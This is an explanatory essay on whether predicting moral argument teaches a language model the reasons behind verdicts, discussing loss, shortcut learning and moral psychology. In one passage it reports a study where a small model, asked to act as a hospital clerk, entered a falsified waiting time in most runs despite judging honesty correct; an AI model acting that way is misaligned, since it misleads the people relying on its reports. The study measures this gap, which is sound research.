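# Whether predicting moral discourse forces a language model to learn the reasons behind moral verdicts

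## What a language model predicts when people argue about right and wrong

A large language model is a computer program that estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of human writing, a good deal of it about right and wrong. People ask strangers on web forums whether they behaved badly, judges explain the sentences they impose, and philosophers attack one another's principles. Most of these writers give reasons for their verdicts, and they sometimes change a verdict when somebody offers a better reason.

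Some researchers hold that a language model cannot become good at predicting moral arguments without learning the reasoning that produces them. Others usually reply that a model can predict the words almost as well from surface patterns in how people talk about morality. The disagreement matters to anyone who gets a sensible moral answer from a chatbot and wonders whether it came from moral reasoning or from those patterns.

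### Prediction, loss and two kinds of model

In next-token prediction, a language model receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might follow. For example, Millière and Buckner (2026) write in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that after "To be or not to", a model might give "be" the highest probability. An algorithm then compares the prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the model's weights, which are its numerical settings, to make the same mistake slightly smaller next time.

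The size of the mistake is the loss, which equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token:

loss = −log₂ p

With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits. The loss is 1 bit on a token to which the model gave a probability of one half, 3 bits on a token at one eighth, and zero on a token the model was certain of. The bit is a natural unit because, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, the loss is also the length of the message needed to transmit the actual outcome, using the model's predictions as the code. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) draws the same link for text, so training a model to predict text amounts to training it to compress text. Next-token training therefore rewards a grasp of moral reasons only to the extent that it reduces the number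 of bits needed to encode the text.

A model with only this training is a base model. Millière and Buckner describe it as good at continuing text plausibly but unable to follow instructions reliably or hold a conversation. Developers therefore add post-training. They train the model further on sample questions with good answers, then adjust it using people's rankings of its responses, so that it favours answers people find helpful, honest and harmless.

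The claim about reasons is about what prediction teaches, so it applies to base models, but most of the models that researchers test on moral questions have also had post-training. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), for example, restricts one of its comparisons to post-trained models because reliable evaluation needs a model that follows instructions consistently. But a post-trained model that gives good moral reasons may have learned them from the sample answers and rankings used in post-training, in which case its success is little evidence of what a model can learn from prediction alone.

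How much post-training changes a model's handling of moral language is unclear, and seems to depend on what is measured. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, examined the internal activity of 14 models, some base and some post-trained, and found that base models already distinguish moral concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty, and that post-training "selectively rewired" this structure. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) reports compatible results for four small models. Post-training reduced the total effect of the models' components on pairs of moral sentences by 13% to 48%, but left each component's share of that effect about the same.

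Models built from the same base model can differ in how consistently they act on their moral judgments. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asked several small models which option a person in a given situation should choose, then separately put each model in that person's place and had it choose. Two of the models came from the same Llama-3.1 base model, one post-trained by Meta and the other by the research institute Ai2. Meta's version sometimes chose what it had judged to be wrong, while the test detected no such gap in Ai2's. Both versions started from the same weights, so what they had learned from prediction cannot explain the difference.

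### A broken promise

This example comes from the philosopher W. D. Ross, with small changes. Ana has promised to meet her friend Ben for lunch. On the way she finds an injured stranger at the roadside and drives him to hospital. Ben waits for her, but she never arrives.

Suppose someone tells this story online and ends with "Ana did the right thing." Almost all of that sentence's moral content is in one token, "right", which could have been "wrong". A model can predict that token from the general fact that stories about someone helping an injured person tend to end in approval.

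Now suppose the writer adds, "because the man could have died, and lunch could wait." The model has more to predict, and the sentence could continue in many ways after "because." The writer might have mentioned the man's pain, Ana's good heart, or what Ben would have done in her place.

Then a second person objects that Ana had a phone and that Ben sat in the restaurant for two hours. The first writer concedes that Ana was right to go but wrong not to send a message, and that she owes Ben an apology. 1000-Word Philosophy's *W.D. Ross's Ethics of "Prima Facie" Duties* (2023) discusses a very similar case, in which one's mother needs the lift, and notes that breaking the promise leaves a duty to make amends. If the objector had instead pointed out that an ambulance was already there when Ana stopped, the natural concession would be that she had no need to miss lunch at all.

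So the wording of the revision depends on what the objection was and how it bears on the verdict. Suppose a model that ignores the objection gives the word "apology" a probability of one sixteenth, and a model that takes the objection into account gives it one half. The first model's loss on that word is 4 bits and the second's is 1 bit, and this 3-bit reduction is the incentive to learn how objections work. But a third model might get most of that reduction by learning that "apology" often appears after "phone" and "waiting".

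Even a careful reader may not be able to tell from a verdict alone which principle is behind it. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) gives two explanations of why someone may break a trivial promise to help the victims of an accident. On the view he attributes to G. E. Moore, helping is right because it produces more good. On Ross's own view, helping is right because the duty to relieve distress is more pressing in those circumstances than the duty to keep the promise, not because of the amount of good it produces. Both views approve of what Ana did. They disagree when keeping the promise and helping someone else would do exactly equal good. Ross would then keep the promise without hesitation, and he argues that the rival view gives no reason to do so. A model trained only on cases like Ana's and their verdicts would have no evidence of which principle the writers were using, or whether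 they all used the same one.

### What "reason" means

Philosophers distinguish several senses of "reason". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) defines a normative reason as a consideration that favours an act. The fact that the man is badly hurt is a normative reason for Ana to drive him to hospital, and the fact that she promised to meet Ben is a reason against it. Both facts count whether or not Ana notices them, and what she ought to do depends on how they weigh against each other.

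A motivating reason is the consideration on which somebody acts. Ideally it is also a good reason, as when Ana stops because the man is hurt. But she may have stopped to get out of lunch. She may also be mistaken. If the man is an actor rehearsing a scene, the reason she acts on is not a fact. The Encyclopedia gives a case that is harder to classify, in which someone runs into a burning house to help a trapped child, but does it for the praise. The rescuer is acting to save the child, but is not responding to the child's danger as a moral reason.

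The same distinction applies to verdicts as well as acts. The person who sides with Ana online may do so because an injury matters more than a lunch, or because he is her brother. The justification he writes underneath is a third thing. It may report what led him to the verdict, or he may have composed it after making up his mind.

Training text contains stated justifications. Normative and motivating reasons affect the loss only through the words people write, so "learning the reasons" is ambiguous. Suppose the regulars on a forum always side with the person telling the story and always present their partiality as fairness. The model with the lowest loss on that forum will predict the same partial verdicts and the same appeals to fairness. It will have learned something true about why those people reach their verdicts, but its low loss would not show whether it has also learned what counts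 in favour of Ana's choice.

### Four things a model might learn

At a minimum, a model might learn which words go with which verdicts, such as "injured" and "hospital" with approval and "broke her promise" with blame. We can test whether it has learned only this by changing the case while keeping the words. If the stranger is now a hospital porter who injured his thumb last year and is late for his shift, the words "stranger", "injured" and "hospital" all remain, but the reason for missing lunch is gone.

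A model might also learn which people offer which justifications. An admirer of Moore will talk about the greater good, a follower of Ross about the more pressing duty, and a forum regular will say that lunch can wait. This is knowledge about people, and next-token training rewards it directly. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that predicting how a forum discussion continues means simulating its participants, including their goals and personalities. They show a base version of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 continuing a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. In the continuation, David has to choose between helping a friend and protecting his own ambitions, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. The model believably depicts a man weighing two considerations and giving in to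 the worse one, but this isn't evidence about whether it can work out which should have won.

It is harder to learn how a consideration bears on cases the model has not seen. Someone who understands why the injury excuses Ana can say what happens to the excuse if the injury is a scratch, if a doctor has already stopped, or if Ben is diabetic and Ana was bringing his insulin. Millière and Buckner distinguish between interpolation, which is prediction for cases close to the training examples, and extrapolation to cases where training gives little or no support. Philosophers have written about promises broken to help accident victims since at least 1930, so a good answer to the plain version of Ana's case is very little evidence that a model can extrapolate. The insulin version is a better test as long as people haven't written about it.

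Finally, the consideration itself, here the man's injury, might affect what the model does when it is the one choosing. Predicting verdicts, even in new cases, does not guarantee this. In one of Reblitz-Richardson's scenarios, Dana works in a hospital office and has to enter the average waiting time in the emergency room. The true figure is thirty-eight minutes, but anything below thirty would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers. A small post-trained model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, consistently judged that Dana should enter the true figure. Put in Dana's place, it entered twenty-nine minutes in 20 of 32 runs. Across the scenarios that met the study's screening rules, the model took the option it had judged to be wrong about one time in five. The exact rate deserves little weight, because language models wrote the scenarios and the model picked its answers from a short menu, but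 the study does show that one can measure judging and choosing separately. Even if a model's choices matched its judgments, that would not establish that the consideration itself affected them, because a model can choose well by following a rule that happens to protect people.

Few people doubt that prediction teaches a model word associations and familiar justifications. The argument from prediction is most interesting, and most contested, as a claim about new cases. Philosophers also disagree about what counts as moral understanding, and a system could predict every verdict a person would give without being moved by any of the considerations involved.

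### Requires, favours or permits

The claim that prediction teaches moral reasons comes in three strengths, and people slide between them.

The strongest version of the claim is that predicting moral argument requires learning the reasons behind the verdicts. Marks and colleagues make a similar claim about cognition in general, writing that "accurate prediction requires learning rich cognitive patterns". Their plainest example is arithmetic, where a model needs the method for multi-digit multiplication to continue a worked solution of 347 × 28. If moral argument is like this, no model can predict it well without the reasons. A single model would refute the claim if it matched the best models on ordinary moral disputes but failed when someone changed the consideration that decides the verdict. A defender can always answer that such a model has not reached the lowest possible loss. This may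 well be true, but the claim is then about an ideal predictor that nobody has built, and it needs a mathematical argument because no experiment on existing models could settle it.

A weaker version has it that prediction *favours* learning the reasons: shortcuts exist, but training pushes models towards the reasons all the same. Here the evidence has to be comparative. One could train two models on the same text, except that in one copy somebody has shuffled the justifications so that they no longer fit their verdicts, and then see which model copes better with the insulin. One could also follow a series of base models and check whether those with lower loss on moral argument do better on altered cases, beyond what their greater general ability would explain. The push may be weak. Donoway and colleagues show in simplified models that what a system learns from rare inputs adds proportionally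 little to its expected performance, and disputes that turn on an unusual consideration are presumably rare. (Their framework deals with later training on labelled examples, so this is a hint and no more.)

The weakest version of the claim is that a network trained only to predict text can learn to track moral reasons, whether or not most do. A single base model that reliably handled new cases would establish this, but a post-trained model would not, because it might have gained the skill in later training. Failures by particular models are weak evidence against the claim. Refuting it would take an argument that no system trained this way could succeed. The popular remark that these systems "just predict the next word" does not show that. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy, because it treats the goal a system was trained on as a full description of what the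 system does.

If a base model continued Ana's story correctly in the ambulance version, the insulin version and fifty more that nobody had written before, that would show that prediction permits a model to learn how such considerations bear on a verdict. Showing that prediction favours such learning would still require a comparison with a model trained on shuffled justifications. The strongest claim, that prediction forces a model to learn this, would remain open, because another model might have reached the same loss in a simpler way.

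## The theoretical argument from prediction to reasons, and the shortcut reply

The argument that prediction teaches moral reasoning starts from the fact that people's words depend on their thinking, just as the first writer's concession about Ana depended on what he made of the point about her phone. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The words of a moral argument depend partly on the reasoning of the people who wrote them.
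2. A model that tracks this reasoning therefore has a lower loss on moral argument than a model that does not.
3. Given enough text and a large enough model, training finds whatever lowers the loss.
4. No simpler regularity lowers the loss by as much.
5. So a model trained until it predicts moral argument well has learned the reasoning behind it.

People's stated reasons may not come from the reasoning that led them to their verdicts, but that is a question for psychology. Critics of the argument mostly attack its assumptions about training. According to the shortcut reply, if a simpler regularity lowers the loss by nearly as much as the reasoning would, a model may learn the regularity and never learn the reasoning.

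### Where the argument comes from

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave a well-known version of this argument in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel had suggested that next-token prediction might never surpass human performance. Sutskever answered that to predict a token well, a model has to understand "the underlying reality" that produced it. He argued that compressing the statistics of what people write requires understanding what it is about people that creates those statistics. He said that people's thoughts, feelings and ideas "could be deduced from next-token prediction".

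Sutskever's earlier claim covers only models that predict "well". When Patel interviewed him again in November 2025, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The two statements are compatible, since models that generalise badly may not predict well enough for the earlier claim to apply to them. But if so, we can infer little from the earlier claim about what any existing model has learned.

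Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a more concrete version in *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* (2025), an online companion to their book about the dangers of advanced AI. In their example, a student asks a physics professor a question, the professor thinks in silence, and the transcript then records the answer. To predict that answer accurately, a model has to work out how the professor will understand the question, what the professor knows, and how the professor will apply that knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a model able to predict an answer the first time it appears must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

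This is hard to deny, but it applies only to models that can predict novel answers. A model might predict the professor's familiar answers, and only the style of the new ones, and still have a low loss on the whole transcript. The inference is also weaker for moral argument than for physics. A mistake in physics usually leads to an answer the professor would not give, so a correct prediction is good evidence of correct reasoning. But Ana's defender could reply to the point about the phone in a dozen sensible ways, and somebody with no views about promises could write several of them.

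Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, makes a more modest claim and illustrates it with an experiment. He argues that language models *sometimes* form approximate, partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations affect which words the models predict. For example, a model continuing the sentence "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that..." has to predict what someone who believes this would say.

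In the experiment, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A authors believe one set of propositions, type B authors a different set, and type O authors everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article consists of ten propositions by a single unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network to predict 10,000 such articles. Halfway through a new article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal activity with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average for type A articles, it produced type A propositions 89% of the time.

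The network was given no information about author types. It learned to distinguish them because an author's type affects every proposition still to come, so the experiment shows that prediction can reward inferring hidden facts about a writer. But the only hidden fact was which of three types the author belonged to. Learning this is closer to learning that forum regulars side with the storyteller than to learning why an injury outweighs a lunch. Andreas describes an earlier experiment with a similar limitation, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. The activity of a single unit in that network predicted with 92% accuracy whether a film review was positive or negative. The network could represent this verdict without representing the reviewer's reasons for it.

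None of these authors was discussing moral reasons. Their examples come from physics, general knowledge and product reviews, and applying their claims to moral argument is a further step.

### Why disputes should teach more than verdicts

As in Ana's case, a story's general tone often reveals the verdict, but a justification leaves more to predict because the writer has to choose one of several considerations that could have supported the verdict.

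A model should learn even more from disputes, since an objection usually answers a particular premise. Suppose the first writer has said that lunch could wait, and the objector replies that Ben had asked to meet because his marriage was ending. This challenges the claim that the lunch was unimportant, but not the seriousness of the injury. The first writer can dispute how urgently Ben needed Ana, or fall back on the injury, but it would be odd to reply that Ana is a careful driver. A model that connects the objection to the premise it attacks can rule out many continuations.

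People also argue by varying the case, asking "Would you say the same if he had only twisted his ankle?" or "What if she had been on her way to her own wedding?" These exchanges compare two nearly identical cases that differ in one consideration, and show whether the verdict changes. A researcher would design much the same comparison to test whether a model tracks the injury or only the word "injured". Because the two cases share nearly all their words, word associations are little help in predicting whether the verdict will change. Such exchanges already appear in the training text, and they are the best support for the theoretical argument.

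Even in a good dispute, though, most words have little to do with the reasons. *BOW* (2025) describes a method for training models to reason about upcoming words, which includes a filter to pick out the words that need reasoning. In one of its examples, someone whose mother gave them socks and a swimsuit "put on a pair of" something to stay warm in winter. Predicting "socks" takes some reasoning, but grammar is enough to predict "of" after "a pair". In "because the man could have died, and lunch could wait", perhaps two or three words depend on why Ana acted well.

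According to *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025), human writing is a compressed representation of an underlying thought process, and the steps of that process are usually not explicit in training data. Both the argument from prediction and the shortcut reply can draw on this, because the text has a thought process behind it for a model to recover but leaves most of that process out.

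### What tracking a reason is worth in bits

An invented example shows how large the incentives might be. On a forum for stories about broken promises, each commenter gives a verdict and then names one of four considerations: how badly somebody needed help, whether anyone else could have helped, how much the promise mattered, or whether the person who broke it sent a message. The table gives the probability that different models assign to the word the commenter writes.

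| What the model predicts | How it does so | Probability of the actual word | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Without tracking reasons | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Verdict | Tracking reasons | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Consideration | Guessing among the four | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Consideration | Keyword rule | 0.80 in 95% of cases, 0.10 in 5% | 0.47 on average |
| Consideration | Tracking reasons | 0.80 | 0.32 |

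Tracking reasons saves 0.25 bits on the verdict. Compared with guessing, it saves 1.68 bits on the consideration, nearly seven times as much. Even the model that tracks reasons reaches only 0.80 on the consideration, because a commenter may have two good considerations and mention just one. So far the example favours the argument.

The keyword rule spoils this. If the story contains the word "phone", the rule predicts a complaint that nobody sent a message, and if it contains "ambulance", the rule predicts the point that somebody else could have helped. In 95% of stories this works as well as tracking reasons. In the remaining 5% the keyword misleads, for instance because the story mentions the phone only to say that its battery was dead. The rule then gives the actual consideration a probability of 0.10, which costs 3.32 bits. Its average loss is

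0.95 × 0.32 + 0.05 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits

So the keyword rule captures about 91% of the 1.68 bits without tracking any reasons, and a model that switched from keywords to reasons would save only another 0.15 bits per comment. If the loss on a whole justification is 300 bits, that saving is 0.05% of it. The saving all comes from stories where the keyword misleads, at 3 bits each.

In this example, the average saving from switching from keywords to reasons is always 3 bits times the share of misleading stories. If the commenters invented more awkward variations, so that keywords misled in 20% of stories instead of 5%, the saving would rise to 0.60 bits, and the keyword rule would capture only about 64% of what tracking reasons would. The predictive advantage of reasons over keywords therefore depends on how often keywords mislead in real moral text.

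It is possible to measure gains of this kind on real text. *RLP* (2025) has a model write a short chain of thought before it predicts the next token, and calculates how much the thought helps:

gain = log₂ p(next token | text and thought) − log₂ p(next token | text alone)

This is a saving in bits, like those in the table. Applied to moral disputes, the method could show which words become easier to predict after a chain of thought. But a chain of thought that only listed the right keywords might help just as much, so a large gain would not show that the thinking resembled the author's.

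### Perfect predictors and trained ones

The strongest version of the argument is about a predictor that could not be improved. The average loss of any model splits into two parts:

average loss = H + D

H is the entropy of the text, the loss that would remain even if one knew the true probability of every next word. People are not perfectly predictable, so H is greater than zero. D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the extra loss a model has because its probabilities differ from the true ones. D is zero only if the model's probabilities are correct in every situation the text contains.

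A perfect predictor of the forum therefore cannot rely on the keyword rule, because the rule gives the wrong probabilities for stories about dead batteries. It has to respond to every difference between cases that affects what people write, including unusual ones. The argument works up to this point, but it does not extend to cases that never occur in the text, and it does not show how the predictor arrives at its probabilities.

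Real models always have some loss beyond that of a perfect predictor. When predicting the consideration, the keyword rule loses 0.15 bits more than the model that tracks reasons. Nobody looking at the total loss on a 300-bit justification would notice the difference, but a model using the rule would do badly in every story where the keyword appears without the reason or the reason without the keyword. Even if a perfect predictor would have to track the reasons, it doesn't follow that a real model that predicts moral argument well does so.

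Defenders can reply that training can pick up small reductions in loss too. An average reduction of 0.15 bits over a million comments adds up to 150,000 bits, all from the 50,000 misleading stories. Those stories also affect training disproportionately, because a model changes more after a bad prediction than after a good one. With the usual loss, the gradient on the correct word's score is proportional to one minus the probability the model gave that word, which is 0.9 in a misleading story and 0.2 in an ordinary one. This hardly matters early in training, when a model can reduce its loss far more by learning grammar and common phrases. Once it has learned those, the misleading stories make up more of what is left to learn.

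This is a good reason not to dismiss the argument just because the savings are small, but it doesn't show that a model will get them by learning the reasons. The model could instead learn a better keyword rule, in which "phone" predicts the complaint unless "battery" or "dead" appears nearby. That patch would leave less to be saved by learning the reasons, and further patches would leave even less. Language models have done well on a test of argument comprehension by relying on similar word cues. A model with enough patches could handle nearly every story on the forum but still fail on the first one in which the phone had fallen into a lake.

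### Different thinking, same text

Some critics doubt that text could reveal the thinking behind it at all. New Savanna's *OpenAI Co-Founder Ilya Sutskever on the mystical powers of artificial neural nets* (2024), a blog post, quotes Sutskever's answer to Patel and asks how a machine that has access only to a stream of tokens could work out the reality behind them. This objection is too general, because it would also rule out inferring the laws of planetary motion from recorded positions in the sky, as astronomers did. Researchers have also trained predictors on board games and on orbits to see how much of a known process they recover. The better objection is that different processes can produce the same text, in which case no amount of text can show which process produced it.

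Suppose 100 people comment on Ana's case. Of these, 72 approve and cite the injury, 8 approve and cite something else, 3 disapprove but mention the injury, and 17 disapprove and cite something else. Two accounts might explain how they arrived at these responses.

On one account, the commenters deliberate. Seventy-five decide that the injury is what matters, and 96% of those then approve. The other 25 focus on something else, and 32% of them approve.

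On the other account, they judge by instinct and rationalise afterwards. Eighty approve, and 90% of those cite the injury as their justification. Of the 20 who disapprove, 15% still mention the injury.

Both accounts yield exactly the same 100 comments. This is no coincidence, because the probability of any combination of verdict and reason can always be broken up either way:

p(reason) × p(verdict | reason) = p(verdict) × p(reason | verdict)

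The loss depends only on the text, so it would be the same whether the commenters had deliberated or rationalised. Training on such comments therefore cannot favour the correct account of how they reached their verdicts.

When people put the verdict first, as in "Ana did the right thing, because the man could have died", a model predicting from left to right follows the same order as a rationaliser, who reaches a verdict and then finds reasons for it. The model predicts whether the writer will approve, then how someone who approves will justify that verdict. This works just as well if the writer deliberated for an hour and then put her conclusion at the top. To predict her comment, the model needs the right frequencies of verdicts and justifications, which it can get without representing her deliberation.

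Andreas accepts that this is a real difficulty. He notes that models often infer the wrong hidden variables when they are not told what those variables are, partly because the data do not settle the answer (unidentifiability). In research on inferring grammar from raw sentences, a few dozen labelled examples improved results dramatically. He suggests that labelling some documents with their authors' beliefs and goals might help in a similar way.

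Defenders can answer that the two accounts agree only because the comments are so short. If both groups learn that the injured man had nothing worse than a scratch, most of the deliberators who had approved because of the injury should change their minds, while the rationalisers should keep their verdict and look for another justification. A long enough dispute can therefore reveal a difference between people that a single comment would not, and representing that difference would help a model trained on many such disputes predict what people say. How well this works depends on how often people challenge each other in this way and how honestly they respond.

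*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) treats text as the product of hidden concepts and formally analyses whether next-token prediction can recover them up to an equivalence class, meaning a set of alternatives that fit the observed text equally well. The analysis assumes plenty of data, a sufficiently expressive model and training that works as intended. The last assumption is much of what critics of the argument dispute.

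*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) argues that a model can predict the next token as well as possible from a summary of the preceding text that keeps everything relevant to what comes next. Under the paper's assumptions, the data determine this summary only up to an invertible change of coordinates, so any two such summaries contain the same information. For moral text, this suggests that an ideal predictor has to preserve every difference in people's thinking that affects what they write later. It need not distinguish deliberators from rationalisers if both write the same things however long the dispute goes on.

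### When the first words give the rest away

Underdetermination means that text may not contain enough information to identify the reasons behind moral verdicts. A separate problem is that a model may not learn those reasons in training even when the text does contain enough information.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, gave models a puzzle that amounts to reading a simple road map. Several roads lead out of a central town, and each passes through its own chain of towns without branching. The model receives a shuffled list of road segments, the name of the central town and the name of a destination at the end of one of the roads. It has to list the towns along the way, starting from the centre. An easy method is to start at the destination, follow the only road back to the centre, and write the result in reverse.

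Models trained on next-token prediction failed to learn it. During training, a model predicts each town given the correct earlier towns. Once it has the first town on the road, it can find each later town, up to the destination, by looking up the one segment that leads onward. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

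The cheat does not work for the first town, because several roads leave the centre. But once the model has learned the cheat, predicting the later towns no longer trains it to trace a road backwards. The only training signal left for that skill is the loss on the first town, which is very hard to learn from. A model that gets four steps of the backward trace right and one wrong ends up at the wrong town, and does no better than guessing. If each of five steps had ten candidate operations, there would be 100,000 combinations to search, with no partial credit.

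The results fit this explanation. The three models that Bachmann and Nagarajan tested found the right route 48% to 50% of the time on maps with two roads and 19% to 20% of the time on maps with five, about what they would get by picking a road at random. For the models that took less compute to train, up to 500 passes through the training data made no difference. When the models were given the first town of a randomly chosen road, they nearly always followed that road to its end, whether or not it led to the destination. But they became almost perfect when they had to write the route backwards from the destination, so the task was well within their abilities.

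Later work confirms the failure. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), a model trained only on next-token prediction did poorly on all four map sizes, while one that also learned to predict the order of upcoming tokens reached perfect accuracy on the largest. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) attributes the failure to optimisation under the next-token objective. These results count directly against the premise that training finds whatever lowers the loss, because training did not find a simple method that would have removed nearly all of the loss on the first town.

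The same problem may arise in moral text when a verdict comes before its reasons. Consider the sentence "Ana did the right thing, because the man could have died". A writer who deliberated had to think of the danger to the man before she could write "right". But a model learning to predict "because the man could have died" already has her verdict in front of it, so it can learn what people tend to say in defence of approval. Only predicting the word "right" trains the model to reach a verdict.

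Bachmann and Nagarajan make a similar conjecture about stories, though they do not discuss moral text. Suppose a character betrays his friend and later turns out to have been a double agent. The novelist had to plan the twist before writing the betrayal. A model could learn to explain betrayals already on the page without learning to plan them. They concede that they have no formal proof, that they have not shown the failure in very large models, and that it may not extend to ordinary text.

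Moral text is probably more forgiving than the maps. One town completely determines the next, but a verdict leaves most of the justification open. A model that has already seen "right thing" must still use the facts of the case to work out which consideration fits. It can also learn one consideration at a time, because a model that takes the injury into account but overlooks the phone will predict the verdict better than one that overlooks both.

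Texts also vary in whether the reasons or the verdict come first. Some judges give their reasons before they announce a sentence, and in a dispute the objection comes before the revised verdict. In these texts a model has to predict the considerations without the verdict as a clue, much as the models in the experiment had to write the route from the destination.

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) responds most directly to the experiment. Frydenlund kept next-token training but made small changes to the puzzle, such as using roads of different lengths, asking for routes to towns partway along a road, or hiding some of the earlier towns during training. With each change, models could learn small versions of the puzzle. Frydenlund's explanation is that a route to a nearby town is an easier version of the same problem, so a model can learn the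 backward trace in pieces. Frydenlund concludes that Bachmann and Nagarajan's claim about next-token prediction, along with their conjecture about more complex tasks, is "unfounded, or at least extremely limited".

This helps the defenders, because moral argument looks more like the modified puzzles than like the original. People argue about both trivial and serious promises, and some cases involve one consideration while others involve six, so a model might learn from easy disputes part of what it needs for hard ones. But none of Frydenlund's methods kept working as the maps grew, and the towns were meaningless labels. The results remove a reason to think that next-token training must fail at such problems, but they are not evidence that it succeeds at moral ones.

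### Right answers without the steps

A model may correctly predict the outcome of a step-by-step process without going through the steps. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied this with automata, simple machines that are always in one of a fixed number of states and may change state with each input. A light switch, for example, has two states, and each press flips it. Suppose the light is initially off, and someone may press the switch at each of 100 moments. To find out whether the light is on at the end, one can follow its state from moment to moment, or count the presses and check whether the total is odd.

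Counting suits transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer has a limited number of layers, often far fewer than the steps in the process it has to predict, but each layer can combine information from many positions at once. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can reproduce any such automaton with a number of layers that grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps. They then trained transformers on 19 automata with sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind.

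On the switch problem, accuracy fell as presses became more or less frequent than in training, probably because the model was counting them and such totals were rare in the training data. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer sequences. Liu and colleagues trained other models to write out the intermediate states while giving more weight to recent ones. These models followed the process step by step and handled both changes.

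Liu and colleagues call any solution that needs far fewer layers than steps a shortcut, even if it is exactly right. It is also a shortcut in the more usual, pejorative sense when a model has learned it only in part, as with the unfamiliar totals. This limits how far the result counts against the argument from prediction. If a model processes the injury, the promise and the phone all at once and gives each its proper weight, it tracks the reasons as well as a person who considers them one by one, so defenders of the argument need not claim that it follows the same order.

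They do need to rule out something like the counting of presses, because a model might learn to count the considerations on each side without weighing them. In everyday disputes, more considerations often favor the better side, so counting would predict most verdicts well. It would fail when one grave consideration stands against several trivial ones, for instance if Ben is waiting for his insulin and the only reasons to drive the stranger are that he has a scratched thumb, the road is pretty, the car needs a run and hospital parking is free.

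Putting the intermediate steps into the training text fixed the problem for the automata. Moral disputes include some of these steps, because people spell out what they had left unsaid when challenged, including how much weight they give each point. A comment with only a verdict and one reason leaves out nearly all of them.

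## Studies of people: whether stated reasons produce moral verdicts

The steps people give in a moral dispute can teach a model moral reasoning only if they resemble the steps that led to the verdict. If people usually reach a verdict first and justify it afterwards, a model that learned the process that produces moral text would have learned to rationalise. Psychologists have tested whether people do this, and they disagree about how often it happens. One study tested it by secretly changing participants' answers.

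### Verdict first, justification later

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg asked people whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug that might save his dying wife, and judged their moral development largely by the reasons they gave. This method assumes that people's reasons produce their verdicts. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, argued that the reasons people give rarely produce their moral verdicts.

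In Haidt's social intuitionist model, a moral verdict usually begins as an intuition. It appears suddenly, with a feeling of approval or disapproval, and the person is not aware of any steps that led to it. Reasoning is slower and conscious, and mostly starts when somebody asks for a justification. Haidt writes that the person then behaves like a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth.

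Haidt argues that people justify their verdicts with norms their culture supplies, such as "unprovoked harm is bad". His example is a child who says that an act is wrong because she'll get punished. Other studies found that young children think hitting is wrong whether or not anyone punishes it, so punishment can't be why they condemn it. The child is probably repeating something an adult once said. If adults do the same, their justifications are stock phrases that fit the verdict, and a language model can learn those without learning anything about how people judge.

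In Haidt's model, one person's reasons can still change another person's verdict by triggering a new intuition. People also adopt their friends' verdicts without hearing any reasons. Someone may override a weak intuition by reasoning, or feel differently after imagining being in another person's position, but Haidt thinks these private changes of mind are rare, except perhaps among philosophers.

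He offered the model only as a plausible alternative, because much of his evidence came from outside morality. In one experiment he cites, people received electric shocks after taking a dummy pill that supposedly caused the same symptoms as a shock. They tolerated four times as much shock as people without the pill, apparently because they blamed the pill for their pounding hearts. Only a quarter of them said they had thought of this. One of the others explained his tolerance by suggesting that he had got used to shocks from building radios as a boy.

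### Julie and Mark

The best-known evidence about moral verdicts comes from interviews that Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) describe in *Moral dumbfounding*. An interviewer told students a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. The interviewer asked whether this was OK, then argued against anyone who said no, reminding students who mentioned inbreeding that pregnancy had been ruled out and students who mentioned emotional harm that there had been none.

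According to Haidt, many people ended up saying something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." He calls it moral dumbfounding when people hold on to a verdict they can't support. The interviewers looked for signs such as confusion, abandoning arguments, declaring the act wrong without giving a reason, and admitting to having no reason. At the start, 20% of the students said the act was OK, and by the end 32% did.

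Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, take these figures to imply a dumbfounding rate of 68%, counting everyone who still disapproved as dumbfounded. They also point out that the original study interviewed only 31 students, all at one American university. A doctoral thesis, *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018), describes the original study as the only direct evidence for dumbfounding up to that time.

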